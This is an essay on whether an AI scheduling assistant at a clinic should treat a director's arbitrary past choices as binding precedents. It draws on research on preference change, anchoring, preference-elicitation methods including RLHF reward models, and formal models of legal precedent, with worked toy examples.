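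A traveller choosing holidays is in the same position as the moviegoer, but the director may not be. Her patients compete for early slots and for their usual doctors. If one patient was seen quickly and another in the same situation has to wait, the second can ask why. The director may then have a reason to choose C even though she picked A for no reason. This reason comes from fairness between patients and doesn't show that she cares more about promptness. She could also be fair in other ways, such as holding a lottery or letting patients take turns, so the reason doesn't commit her to early slots.

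Legal precedent can also be useful even if the first decision was wrong. Nozick reports legal theorists' claim that it lets people predict what courts will do and plan accordingly, though he had not checked the evidence. Similarly, the clinic's receptionists may have started telling callers that open cases go to the earlier slot. If so, the director has a reason to keep to that practice because people rely on it.

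Nozick also explains why a run of similar choices may support no conclusion about the next one. If all the coins in someone's pocket are dimes, it doesn't follow that another coin would be a dime if it were there. The law of falling bodies, by contrast, does support a claim about an object that has not yet fallen. Nozick thinks past judgments about what is right support new ones only when they fall under a general principle that, like a scientific law, applies to new cases. Ten picks that all happened to go to the earlier slot would therefore not support choosing the earlier slot next time.

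The director could also decide about later cases in advance. *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & Division of Deliberative Labor* (Ferrero, 2010) develops Raz's idea that such a decision gives a person an exclusionary reason, meaning a reason not to act on certain other reasons. If she decides on Monday that all of Friday's open cases will go to the earlier slot, she has a reason on Friday not to reopen the question. That reason covers only the cases she decided about, and when she answered "A", she was deciding about one patient.

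### Precedents against temptation

The psychiatrist George Ainslie uses the word "precedent" for something a person sets for her own future conduct. His theory starts from the finding that people value a reward much more when it is very close. In a simple version, a reward's present value is its full value divided by one plus the delay in days. Suppose a drink tonight has a full value of 9 and a clear head tomorrow has a full value of 16. Tonight their present values are 9 and 8, so the person chooses the drink, although a week earlier she would have chosen the clear head.

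Ainslie's remedy is for her to treat tonight's choice as a test case. If she expects to do on later evenings whatever she does tonight, she is choosing between a series of drinks and a series of clear heads. Over three such evenings, five days apart, the drinks are worth about 11.3 to her tonight and the clear heads about 11.6, so she now has enough reason to abstain. In Ainslie's terms, she is following a personal rule, and a lapse is harmful because it makes her expect further lapses.

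This mechanism depends on a ranking the person already has. She prefers the clear head except when the drink is close, and the rule protects that preference from a brief reversal. When the director's options are incomparable, she has no such ranking to protect. If she chooses A one week and D the next, she hasn't given in to anything, and she has no reason to expect worse choices later.

Ainslie's account would apply to a different director, one who firmly believes in continuity but gives away early slots whenever a patient complains. An assistant could help her by holding her to a rule, but her past answers would be a poor source for that rule because they would include the lapses she wants to avoid.

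### Whether choosing changes what people like

The views so far concern what the director has reason to do. Psychologists have studied whether people come to like an option more after choosing it, as the director might with prompt slots. In the standard experiment, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956, people rate several items, choose between two of them, and then rate them all again. They usually rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected item lower, an effect called the spreading of alternatives. As Lee and Holyoak (2023) explain, researchers have commonly attributed this to cognitive dissonance. On this account, rejecting something you like about as much as the thing you chose is uncomfortable, and widening the gap between the two relieves the discomfort.

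Chen and Risen challenged this interpretation in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010). Ratings are imprecise, and a choice reveals something about what the person already liked. Suppose 100 people each give two posters 6 out of 10, but half of them really like the first poster a point more and half the second. Each person takes the poster they really like more. When they rate the posters again, their errors will cancel out on average, and the chosen poster will come out a point ahead even though nobody's liking has changed.

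The challenge is strong, but it does not rule out the effect. In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi showed that the mathematical proof behind the challenge is incorrect as stated. They also noted that spreading occurs when people choose blind, and a blind choice cannot reveal which item someone already liked. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021), a meta-analysis of studies whose designs avoid the statistical problem, concluded that choices change preferences as well as reflecting them.

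Other experiments have found no evidence that choosing changes preferences. In *Do Choices Affect Preferences?*, participants compared the items directly instead of only rating them. *Does choice change preferences?* describes a large preregistered experiment with monetary gambles, in which people's decisions affected their pay. The experiment in effect randomised people's first choices, so that those choices carried no information about their tastes, and found no evidence that people later favoured the options they had "chosen" over those they had "rejected". On balance, choosing probably does change some preferences, but an assistant shouldn't assume that it changed a particular one.

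When a choice does change a preference, the change need not involve any reflection. *When Not Choosing Leads to Not Liking* reports seven experiments in which 189 infants who could not yet talk also showed preferences that followed from their choices. An infant who likes a toy less after passing it over has not weighed any considerations or committed herself to a value. If the director's liking for prompt slots grew in the same way, it would be a real preference that she had never reflected on.

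### Stable preferences with an arbitrary start

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed how orderly such preferences can look. They offered 55 business students six products, including a computer keyboard, a trackball and two wines. Each student first said whether they would buy each product at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. The answers could lead to real purchases.

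Students with above-median numbers offered between 57% and 107% more than those with below-median numbers, depending on the product. For the keyboard, the top fifth of students by number offered $56 on average, and the bottom fifth offered $16. The students knew where their numbers came from, and the numbers plainly had nothing to do with the value of a keyboard.

Their offers were still sensible relative to one another. More than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one. Ariely and his colleagues call this combination coherent arbitrariness. The first valuation is largely arbitrary, but later ones are consistent with it, because people are good at judging how much better one thing is than another of the same kind.

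The size of the effect is in doubt. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012) used the same procedure and found only very weak effects with common market goods and none with gambles. So an arbitrary number probably doesn't triple what people will pay in most settings. But even a weaker effect would affect what an assistant can infer from consistent answers.

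Suppose the director has no view on how to weigh promptness against continuity, picks A, and then answers later questions consistently with that choice. She takes C over D, and declines an early slot only when it would greatly reduce continuity. The assistant could fit a weight of about 0.6 to her answers and predict the next one correctly. But if she had happened to pick B first, her answers might have fitted a weight of 0.4 equally well. Their consistency is good evidence that she has a preference now, but much weaker evidence that she had one before the first question or that she ever thought about it.

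An arbitrary origin doesn't by itself discredit a preference. Someone may have taken up the piano because a neighbour was selling one, and thirty years later care about it as much as anything in her life. She knows how it began and wouldn't give it up for that reason. The director, however, may never have noticed that her preference for prompt slots began when she tapped the upper of two buttons.

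### Preferences that the assistant helps to form

An AI assistant both asks the first question and later uses the answer. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that AI designers should stop treating preferences as fixed targets, because interacting with a system helps to form them. They cite research showing that asking people what they want can change what they want, and that choices most often alter preferences that are weak or uncertain. An assistant that asks only when its principal has no clear preference is therefore asking when its questions are most likely to influence what she wants.

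Kanwal and Tran sketch a mathematical model in which a person's preferences, her beliefs and the state of the world all change from step to step. Each step depends on the system's action and, separately, on how the system presents information and asks for input. In the clinic, booking a slot is an action, while the order of the slots on the screen and the choice of which pair to ask about first are presentation. A designer who checked only the bookings could miss how the order of the slots was shaping the director's preferences.

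Kanwal and Tran consider it impossible for systems to avoid all influence, so they don't ask for that. They would instead require, among other things, "reflective endorsement", which means that when the person later looks back over everything that happened, her dissatisfaction with it must stay below a set limit. A system would fail this requirement if a director came to regret how many patients had lost their usual doctor.

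The test works less well on a preference that the assistant itself produced, because she would look back with that same preference. If her first pick gradually led her to put speed first, she will approve of a year of prompt bookings, but if she had started with B, she might have approved equally of a year of continuity. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the verdict depends on when the person gives it, and they want limits on manipulation. Their proposal is a framework that they have not tested on a working system.

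Her approval would count for more if she knew the history. The assistant could tell her that her answers have favoured prompt slots since the first question, and that the prompt slot was at the top of the screen when she answered that one. If she considers this and still wants to put promptness first, she is doing something close to what Chang means by committing, whatever led to her first answer. If she says she had never thought about it, the assistant has learned that its precedents came from habit.

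## How treating past choices as preferences removes incomparability

An assistant that cannot find out why the director answered as she did could treat every answer as a preference. Each answer then rules out part of her weight range, and the assistant works out later bookings from the weights that remain. This shrinking of the range is called collapse. After enough answers, hardly any weights remain, and the assistant acts as if she ranked every pair of slots, even if she had no preference in any of the cases it asked her about.

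### Five patients

Five patients need appointments, and each can have an earlier slot or a later one with their usual doctor. As before, the earlier slot wins if w, the weight on promptness, exceeds a threshold. That threshold is the continuity lost by taking the earlier slot, divided by the sum of that loss and the promptness gained. The last two columns of the table show what the assistant does in two possible weeks. The cases are invented, and the clinic calculations are illustrations, not published results.

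| Case | Promptness gained | Continuity lost | Earlier slot wins if w exceeds | First week | Second week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 | Asks; she chooses early | Asks; she chooses usual doctor |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 0.625 | Asks; she chooses usual doctor | Books usual doctor |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 0.4 | Books early | Asks; she chooses usual doctor |
| 4 | 8 | 7 | 0.467 | Books early | Books usual doctor |
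| 5 | 5 | 6 | 0.545 | Asks | Books usual doctor |

All five thresholds fall between 0.3 and 0.7, so an assistant that didn't remember past answers would ask about every patient. In the first week, the director chooses the earlier slot in case 1. If that answer expresses a preference, her weight is above 0.5. Choosing the usual doctor in case 2 then puts her weight below 0.625. At every weight between 0.5 and 0.625, the earlier slot wins cases 3 and 4, so the assistant books it without asking and needs to ask again only in case 5.

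In the second week she gives the opposite answer in case 1, choosing the usual doctor, and her range becomes 0.3 to 0.5. That settles cases 2 and 5 in favour of the usual doctor. When she chooses the usual doctor again in case 3, the range narrows to 0.3 to 0.4, which settles case 4 the same way. She answers two questions, and all five patients see their usual doctor.

If the director has a definite weight, the assistant has saved her some work. If she was choosing arbitrarily, the patient in case 4 gets an early slot in one week and a familiar doctor in the other because she settled other people's appointments differently.

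The booking in case 4 also depends on an assumption about how she trades continuity against promptness. Case 3 gains more promptness than case 1 for the same loss of continuity, so even a strict a fortiori rule, which extends a decision only to cases at least as strong for the side that won, would settle it. Case 4 gains more promptness than case 1 but also loses more continuity, so the assistant can settle it only by assuming that people trade the two at a constant rate, and that someone who gives up 4 points of continuity for 4 of promptness would also give up 7 for 8. A director might reasonably refuse the second trade, for example if losing 7 points meant that the patient would never see the same doctor twice.

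### Fewer questions, with or without a preference

Suppose many more patients arrive, and their cases have thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1. The assistant asks only when a threshold falls inside the range, so the share of cases in which it asks equals the length of the range. At the start the range runs from 0.3 to 0.7, so the assistant asks in 40% of cases.

Each question cuts the range at the new case's threshold, which is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range. Suppose the cut divides the range into fractions x and 1 − x. If the director has a true weight, equally likely to be anywhere in the range, it lies in the first piece with probability x and in the second with probability 1 − x. The assistant keeps the piece that contains the true weight, so the average fraction kept is x² + (1 − x)². Averaged over all positions of the cut, this is two thirds.

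If she tosses a coin instead, the assistant keeps each piece half the time, so the average fraction it keeps is x/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1/2, wherever the cut falls.

After five answers, the expected share of cases that the assistant asks about has fallen from 40% to about 5.3% for a director with a true weight, and to 1.25% for one who tosses a coin. The number of questions therefore falls faster when the director has no preference. A true weight is more likely to lie in the larger piece of the range, so answers based on one tend to preserve more of the range, while coin tosses discard the larger piece as often as the smaller one. Thresholds in a real clinic would probably cluster, and the rates would differ, but any answer that the assistant treats as a preference removes part of the range, so a fall in the number of questions doesn't show that the assistant has found a preference.

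Coin tosses also tend to push the weight towards an extreme. If the process continues until the range shrinks to a single point, that point follows an arcsine distribution, which is most concentrated at the ends. There is about a 41% chance that it lands below 0.34 or above 0.66, the outermost tenths of the original range, compared with 20% for a true weight equally likely to be anywhere in that range. A director with no view is thus fairly likely to end up with an assistant that strongly favours one side.

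The difference between two thirds and one half arises because the assistant takes patients as they come. Researchers who design questionnaires usually choose the questions. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method* (Wei, Liu and Xu, 2026) describes a standard marketing technique, the polyhedral method, which starts with a set of possible weights on a product's features and asks a customer to compare two products designed so that either answer removes about half of the set. An assistant could do the same with hypothetical patients. Five such questions would cut the director's range to about 1.25% whether or not she had a preference, so how fast the range shrank would not indicate whether she had one.

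### Why the record looks consistent

If the assistant asked about all five cases, a director who tosses coins would probably contradict herself. Her answers fit a single weight only if she chooses the earlier slot in every case with a threshold below that weight and the usual doctor in every case with a threshold above it. With five different thresholds, only six of the 32 possible sets of answers have this pattern, so she would contradict herself about 81% of the time. With ten cases, she would do so about 99% of the time.

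The assistant with a memory never encounters a contradiction, because it asks only about cases whose threshold lies inside the current range of weights, and either answer leaves some weights that fit everything she has said. This holds however many cases she decides by tossing a coin, so her record is as consistent as it would be if she had thought carefully about every patient.

Complaints are unlikely to expose the problem either. Every booking falls within the range the director originally allowed, so if she has no preference within that range, she has no reason to object.

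The same rule for choosing questions makes slips permanent. Suppose the director's true weight is 0.45 but she taps the wrong button in case 1. Her range becomes 0.5 to 0.7, which excludes her true weight, and the assistant will never again ask about a case with a threshold below 0.5. It will book the earlier slot for every patient whose threshold is between 0.45 and 0.5, even though she would want the usual doctor. The only sign of the mistake in the record, and a faint one, is that all her later answers will favour the usual doctor, because each new threshold is above her true weight. The range will therefore shrink towards 0.5. An assistant could watch for such one-sided runs, but chance or a true weight just above 0.5 could also produce a short one.

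### Asking again about settled cases

The assistant can test its precedents by asking about cases that it would otherwise settle itself. Suppose it has one recorded answer for case 1 and presents the same choice five more times. If the principal decides by tossing a coin, the probability that she contradicts her first answer at least once is 31/32, or about 97%. The assistant can also ask about other settled cases and compare her answers with the bookings it would have made. If she is tossing a coin, each answer still has an even chance of a mismatch, and she is less likely to notice that she is being tested.

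The audit has to draw on the 40% of cases that began open, because even a director with no settled weight prefers one slot in cases outside the original range. Once the range has collapsed, checking one in eight of that 40% means asking about five questions per 100 bookings, compared with 40 for an assistant with no memory.

But people with real preferences also change their answers. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The larger of their two studies reported results for 52 participants who had each answered at least 300 questions. On three pairs where almost everyone agreed, participants repeated their usual choice more than 99% of the time. On three controversial pairs, they departed from it 12% to 14%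 of the time on average. Individuals ranged from perfectly stable to evenly split, and only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

A departure rate of 14% is enough to make the simplest version of the audit unreliable. A director who has a preference but gives the opposite answer 14% of the time has about a 60% chance of contradicting herself at least once in six answers. A single reversal is therefore weak evidence about whether a director has a preference.

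Counting reversals works better but takes longer. Over twenty audit questions, a coin-tosser would disagree with the assistant's bookings ten times on average, and at least six times about 98% of the time. If the bookings match her real preference and she slips 14% of the time, she would disagree about three times on average, and six or more times only about 5% of the time. At five audit questions per 100 bookings, twenty questions take 400 bookings, or two working weeks for a clinic that fills 40 slots a day.

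The assistant can learn more by noting where the director reverses herself. Boerstler and colleagues used each participant's answers to estimate how much weight the participant gave to each feature of a patient, then used those weights to score the patients. On the controversial pairs, answers were more stable when the two patients' scores were further apart. A director with a real but unsteady preference should likewise waver over close cases and rarely over clear ones. After the first week her range is 0.5 to 0.625, so case 3, with a threshold of 0.4, ought to be fairly clear. If she reverses herself there as often as in case 5, the weight the assistant inferred is probably not hers.

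An assistant should probably not treat a principal's slow answer as a firmer precedent than a quick one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that systems that infer preferences should give more weight to decisions people deliberated over for longer. But Boerstler and colleagues found that on the controversial pairs, answers that went against a participant's usual choice took longer on average than answers that agreed with it, in one case 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1. A long pause may mean that someone is thinking carefully, or that she cannot find a reason to choose either option.

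A failed audit also does not show why the answers changed. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with 404 people who each completed three to five sessions. Participants changed their answers to repeated pairs between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and most often on pairs with more trade-offs. Some gradually relied on fewer features of the patients, perhaps because they were tired or had worked out what mattered to them. Others weighted the features differently from one session to the next. Keswani and colleagues conclude that repeated choices rarely show why a particular person changed, and that researchers also need to collect people's reasons.

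The assistant should restore the range to 0.3 to 0.7 if the director was tossing coins, but discard only the older answers if she has changed her mind. In three of the four comparisons that Keswani and colleagues made in the kidney experiment, models trained on one session became worse at predicting later answers from the least stable participants. So a precedent from a principal whose answers are unstable can go out of date within days, even if it expressed a preference when she gave it.

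Repeating questions could also produce false stability. A director who remembers choosing the earlier slot may choose it again just to be consistent, and would then pass the audit even if they first chose by tossing a coin. Boerstler and colleagues swapped the patients' positions on the screen and reordered their features to make participants less likely to recognise a pair.

### A small-improvement test for the assistant

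Collapse also changes how the assistant responds to small improvements, which anyone with access to the assistant can check without asking the director. In the earlier example, slot A scores 8 for promptness and 4 for continuity, and slot B scores 4 and 8. If enough answers have narrowed the range to a single weight of 0.51 on promptness, A scores 6.04 and B scores 5.96, so the assistant books A.

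If B's continuity rises from 8 to 8.4, its score rises to about 6.16 and the assistant switches to B. Under the original range, the assistant still asks after the same change, because the threshold for A to win moves only from 0.5 to about 0.52 and some weights still favour each slot. Even if B's continuity were 10, the threshold would be 0.6 and the pair would stay incomparable.

The director might regard 0.4 points of continuity as far too little to decide who sees which doctor, but for the collapsed assistant, anything above about 0.16 points is enough. The small-improvement test checks for this sensitivity, and by that test the assistant treats A and B as very nearly equal, while the director treats them as incomparable.

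If the range of weights has narrowed only to 0.505–0.515, the assistant books A when B's continuity is 8, asks when it is between about 8.08 and 8.25, and books B when it is higher. An engineer could run this check at intervals and plot the width of the band of continuity scores at which the assistant asks. If the band narrows steadily while the director has reported no new preferences, that is evidence that the assistant's precedents are making her ranking complete.

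The assistant's apparent uncertainty is a poor guide to whether options are incomparable. A common measure of uncertainty in AI systems is policy entropy, which is high when a system gives several actions similar probabilities. Wang points out that high entropy does not identify incomparable options, because it can also occur when options are equal or the system lacks information. Low entropy can also mislead. An assistant whose range of choices has collapsed would have low entropy about nearly every booking, including those on which the director has no view.

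### Learning methods that assume a complete ranking

The methods that engineers use to learn preferences share the main features of the toy clinic assistant. Wei and colleagues explicitly assume that there is one true utility function, that the customer answers without error, and that each answer cuts the set of possible weights. They choose the cuts in a way that guarantees the set keeps shrinking towards the true weights, at a rate they can calculate. This improves on earlier methods, which had no such guarantee, when the customer has definite weights. But the same procedure would also shrink the set for a customer without definite weights, leaving weights that describe nobody. The guarantee would not help anyone detect this, because it concerns only the size of the set.

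The polyhedral approach can also stop for the same reason that the clinic's questions stop. *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization*, a 2025 paper on planning problems with several aims, describes the dominant approach as one in which each query reduces the uncertainty over the weights until all the remaining weights lead to the same solution. The questioner then has an answer, but may have reached it by discarding weights that the person's attitudes did not rule out.

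Some of these methods allow for a person who has no preference, but only when she values the options equally. In *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility* (2025), which deals with choices between gambles, the questioner may record either option as the answer if the person is indifferent. This is harmless for a true tie, because her weight then lies on the boundary of the cut, which both halves include. But if the options are incomparable, her range of weights extends on both sides of the cut, so recording either option discards weights she had not ruled out.

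AI companies use a related method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to train language models on human judgments. People compare pairs of outputs, and a reward model learns to give each output a single score that predicts their choices. Under the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers one output depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give even odds, a difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring output a probability of about 73%, and a difference of 2 gives it about 88%.

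The reward model cannot represent incomparable options, where the choice stays open even if one option improves slightly. If a person answers once, the model learns to score the chosen option higher. If the person answers many times and splits evenly, it learns to score the two options equally, so a slight improvement to either one makes it score higher.

An audit also wouldn't help much if the assistant passed the new answers to such a model. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a common family of models in which people usually choose the better option, and a single number sets how reliably they do so. These models could represent a director who keeps reversing herself as having a definite preference but low reliability. The audit is useful only if the assistant can record the result as "no preference".

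The choice of questions is similar too. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) explains that in the original form of the method, engineers train several reward models and ask people about the comparisons on which the models disagree most. These models look much like Wang's set of scoring functions, but Wang wants the disagreement to persist, while the engineers collect answers to remove it. An arbitrary answer would help remove it just as well as a considered one.

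Researchers face the same problem when they study the preferences of AI systems. *Utility Engineering* (2025) had 23 language models choose between pairs of outcomes. Larger models were more decisive, which the paper interprets as "emerging completeness". Their preferences were also less likely to form cycles, and a single utility function predicted their choices better. The decline in cycles is stronger evidence of order than the clinic's record, since random choices would produce many cycles. But a forced choice cannot show that a model would have ranked the pair if it could have declined, and the earlier experiments with people suggest that the option to decline can make a large difference.

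A learner can preserve incomparability by treating "incomparable" as a separate answer. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, note that engineers commonly discard comparisons that a person declines to make, as if the person had failed at the task. They propose a model with four possible answers: the first option is better, the second is better, the two are equivalent, or they are incomparable. The model scores each option separately on every objective. It predicts a preference when one option is ahead overall, and incomparability when some objectives strongly favor one option and others strongly favor the other.

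With two objectives, this is close to using a range of weights. For the director's original range of 0.3 to 0.7, a slot wins at every weight if its average lead across the two criteria is more than 0.2 times the gap between its two leads. In Case 1 the leads are +4 and −4, so the average is 0, the gap is 8, and the pair is incomparable. The version of A with continuity 7 leads B by +4 and −1. Its average lead is 1.5 and the gap is 5, so it needs a lead of more than 1 and wins at every weight. The model of Drago and colleagues gives the same boundary, except in how it treats near-ties, when its sensitivity to conflict is set at about 0.28. It also adds noise, so a person close to the boundary sometimes gives a different answer.

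A learner of this kind can treat a "no preference" answer as evidence that the range is wide, whereas the clinic assistant can only narrow the range. If the director had answered "incomparable" in case 1 instead of tossing a coin, that answer would help keep similar cases open.

The extra answer, "incomparable", makes learning harder. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that meets their basic requirements gives a convex (bowl-shaped) learning problem. Training may therefore stop at a fit that is better than similar fits but not the best overall, and their bound on the resulting error includes a term that grows with the share of incomparable answers. With two objectives, the answers determine each objective's scores except for a common scale of conflict and which scores belong to which objective. With three or more, infinitely many different sets of scores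 can predict the same answers, so an assistant weighing promptness, continuity and cost might know that the director is conflicted without knowing which values are in conflict.

The results are mainly mathematical, illustrated by a small simulated grid world, and they assume that a person's "incomparable" answers follow the model. The fourth answer prevents collapse only to the extent that the person uses it, so a director who says "early" when she has no preference would still lead to a wrong inference.

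## How far a past resolution reaches: rules from legal precedent

An assistant could also slow the collapse by letting each answer settle fewer later cases. Courts in common-law countries such as England and the United States have a similar problem, because their decisions bind later judges even though nobody has ranked every consideration a future dispute might raise. Legal theorists have worked out fairly precisely how far one decision reaches. It is less clear whether their methods suit one person's choices.

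### Following, distinguishing and overruling

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* uses the example of trust property, which one person (the trustee) holds for the benefit of another. A trustee wrongly gives some of it to someone who paid nothing but acted in good faith, and the court orders the recipient to return it. The ratio, the part of the judgment that binds later courts, is roughly that anyone who receives trust property in breach of trust without paying for it must give it back.

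A later court *follows* this decision if it orders the next such recipient to return the property. If the next recipient has already used the property as security for a loan, the court may *distinguish* the case by ruling that recipients who relied on the gift like this can keep it. The first decision still stands but covers fewer cases. A court *overrules* the decision if it declares it wrong and ends its binding force, which only some courts can do.

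Distinguishing has two formal limits. The new ruling must keep every condition in the old ratio and add at least one more, and it must still support the result of the first case. So the later court can't let a recipient keep the property merely because she acted in good faith, since the first recipient also acted in good faith and lost.

All this depends on which cases count as the same. In a famous case, a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it, and the court held the manufacturer liable. The decision might cover only drinks, or everything people consume, or any product that can injure someone if its maker is careless. Later judges choose between these readings mainly by studying the first court's reasoning. The clinic's assistant has no reasoning to study, because it has only the letter "A".

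### The result model

The philosopher John Horty devised two formal models of how precedent binds. *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent* (Mullins, 2026) sets out both. Each model describes a dispute by its factors, which are relevant facts that favour one side or the other.

Under the a fortiori rule in Horty's result model, a later court must decide for the side that won an old case if the new case is at least as strong for that side. The new case is at least as strong if it contains every factor that favoured the winner in the old case and no factor for the loser that the old case lacked. The reasons the earlier court gave do not affect this test.

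Mullins imagines an airline that refuses to let a passenger bring his pet crocodile on board. The passenger claims discrimination and loses. The one factor in his favour was that the animal was on a leash or in a cage, and the one in the airline's favour was that the animal posed a safety or hygiene risk. If another passenger brought an unrestrained crocodile, the airline would have to win again, because its case would be stronger. But if the next animal were an assistance dog, on a leash and posing some risk, the court could decide either way, because the dog's role is a new factor in the passenger's favour.

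The clinic's cases have scores instead of factors, but the a fortiori rule still applies if we assume that only differences in score matter. In the first week, the director chose the earlier slot in case 1, where it gained 4 points of promptness and lost 4 of continuity. The assistant then books the earlier slot whenever it gains at least 4 points of promptness and loses at most 4 of continuity. That covers case 3 but not case 4, where the loss of continuity is larger, and neither of her first two answers covers case 5. The assistant therefore asks about four of the five patients. It would ask about three if it treated her answers as preferences and fitted a weight to them, and about all five if it had no memory. In the second week, when the director chooses the usual doctor in cases 1 and 3, the assistant asks three questions under the a fortiori rule and two with the fitted weight.

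The additional questions can show that no single weight fits the director's answers. Suppose that in the first week she chooses the usual doctor in case 4. That answer requires a weight below 0.467, but her answer in case 1 requires one above 0.5. Perhaps she objects more and more strongly as the loss of continuity grows, or perhaps she has no settled weight. An assistant that fits weights would miss this conflict, because after case 1 it books case 4 without asking her. With the a fortiori rule, if a director decided by tossing coins, no single weight would fit her answers in about 56% of such weeks.

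The rule still leads to collapse, but more slowly. Each answer settles some later cases and reopens none, so the number of open cases can only fall.

### The reason model

Horty's other model, the reason model, builds on earlier work by the legal philosopher Grant Lamond and gives force to the reason a court states. A case consists of its facts X, the winning side s, and the court's reason R, a set of factors in X that favour s. The decision ranks R above every reason for the losing side present in X. Any reason that contains all of R's factors and others is at least as strong as R, so it also ranks above those reasons.

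A set of decisions is inconsistent if it ranks reason U above reason V and also V above U. A later court may decide for a side on a particular reason only if the decision keeps the set consistent. If one side has no reason that passes this test, the court must decide for the other.

In the crocodile case the court relied on the risk, so it ranked the risk above the leash or cage. A court that hears the dog's case can't give the leash as its reason to rule for the passenger, but it can give the fact that the dog was an assistance animal, since the first court never weighed that fact against the risk.

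The two models can also lead to different outcomes. Suppose the director has a patient who is in pain, will soon travel abroad, and has a long-term illness. The pain and the trip favour the earlier slot, and the illness favours the usual doctor. The director chooses the earlier slot and adds, "because of the pain". The next patient is in pain and has a long-term illness but isn't travelling.

The result model leaves this second case open because the argument for the earlier slot is weaker than in the first. The reason model settles it in favour of the earlier slot, because the director has ranked pain above long-term illness and nothing new favours the usual doctor. If a third patient is in pain, has a long-term illness and is also frightened of unfamiliar doctors, that fear is a new reason to choose the usual doctor, so the assistant should ask.

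The more factors a reason includes, the fewer cases it covers. If the director had said "because of the pain and the trip", her decision would not have applied to the patient who wasn't travelling. If she gives no reason, a cautious assistant can treat everything that favoured the slot she chose as her reason, and the reason model then requires exactly what the result model does. So the reason model's extra reach comes entirely from the reason she states.

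Stated reasons are less useful when cases have scores. In *Modifying the reason model* (2020), Horty reports that the reason model collapsed into the result model once he extended it to facts that come in degrees, and he proposes a repair. The clinic example suggests that this happens because almost any difference in score gives someone grounds not to follow the precedent. If a new slot gains 3.9 points of promptness instead of 4, a scheduler could distinguish the two cases by citing a fact absent from the first, that the slot gains less than 4.

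### When past decisions conflict

An assistant that asks only about open cases never collects answers that break the a fortiori rule. It will start to collect them if it also audits settled cases or the director overrides a booking.

*A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives a simple example of conflicting precedents. The plaintiff wins one case, and the defendant wins another that was stronger for the plaintiff. The two decisions can then require opposite judgments in a third case, and the facts of that case alone don't settle which decision to follow.

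The original reason model can't handle a record that already contains a conflict, because it requires each new decision to keep the record consistent. Canavotto's *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* (2022) develops Horty's suggestion that a court need only avoid adding *new* inconsistencies.

Suppose the director has made the decision about the patient with the trip abroad. Later she chooses the usual doctor for someone who is in pain, has a long-term illness and is frightened of unfamiliar doctors, and she gives the illness as her reason. She has now ranked pain above illness and illness above pain. The next patient has all three of these features and also a trip abroad. Canavotto's rule leaves both outcomes open. The illness and the fear together can justify choosing the usual doctor, but the illness alone can't, because the first decision ranked the pain and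 the trip together above the illness, and she has never ranked the illness above the two together. By the same reasoning, the pain and the trip together can justify the earlier slot, but the pain alone can't.

Canavotto proves that this rule never imposes contradictory duties, so in every situation the record requires one outcome, requires the other, or permits both. An assistant could book in the first two situations and ask in the third. The check is also practical because the number of comparisons grows with the number of stored decisions instead of doubling with each additional factor.

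*The Result Model under Inconsistent Knowledge* (Morello, Ciabattoni and Gray) handles conflicts statistically. The method treats each applicable precedent as uncertain evidence, learns from data how reliable it is, and produces a decision with a confidence score. This would suit a director who has a preference but sometimes taps the wrong button. If she decides by tossing a coin, high confidence would show only that her tosses in similar cases happened to fall the same way.

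### Why the a fortiori rule fails for picks

The a fortiori rule is sound when the past answer expressed a preference. If the director prefers A to B, she should also prefer any slot at least as good as A on both criteria to any slot no better than B on either. This reasoning doesn't apply if she picked A without preferring it, because an improved A may still be incomparable with B, which is what the small-improvement test checks for. In case 3, for example, the threshold of 0.4 is inside the director's original range of 0.3 to 0.7, so if she had no preference in case 1, she may well have none in case 3.

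The example is typical. The assistant consults its record only when a case falls inside her original range, because outside it one slot wins at every weight. If that range describes her attitudes correctly and her answers have not changed them, she has no preference about any booking that depends on a precedent.

A weaker conclusion still holds. When the assistant extends the director's pick a fortiori, it may book an option she doesn't prefer, but it won't book one she likes less than the alternative. If she preferred a weaker B to a stronger A, she would also have preferred B to A, and presumably she did not, since she was willing to take A. This guarantee, which a fitted weight doesn't offer, holds even if the assistant has her weight range wrong or she doesn't trade promptness for continuity at a constant rate. It fails if she tapped the wrong button or if something outside the two scores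 matters to her.

The reason model needs more from her, since it turns "because of the pain" into a ranking of pain above long-term illness that also applies to cases she has never seen. A person who picks the earlier slot arbitrarily can still truthfully give a reason for it when asked why, because each of two incomparable options has something in its favour. The model would then wrongly rank that reason above the reasons for the other slot.

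### Whether a decision can bind because someone made it

A defender of precedent can reply that courts never needed a ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two kinds of authority. A decision has *theoretical* authority if its circumstances give good reason to believe it was correct. It has *practical* authority if it helps to make the law, so that later courts must follow it whether or not it was correct. Sometimes the conflicting considerations in a case cannot be ranked, and the court's decision then changes the law without being a mistake.

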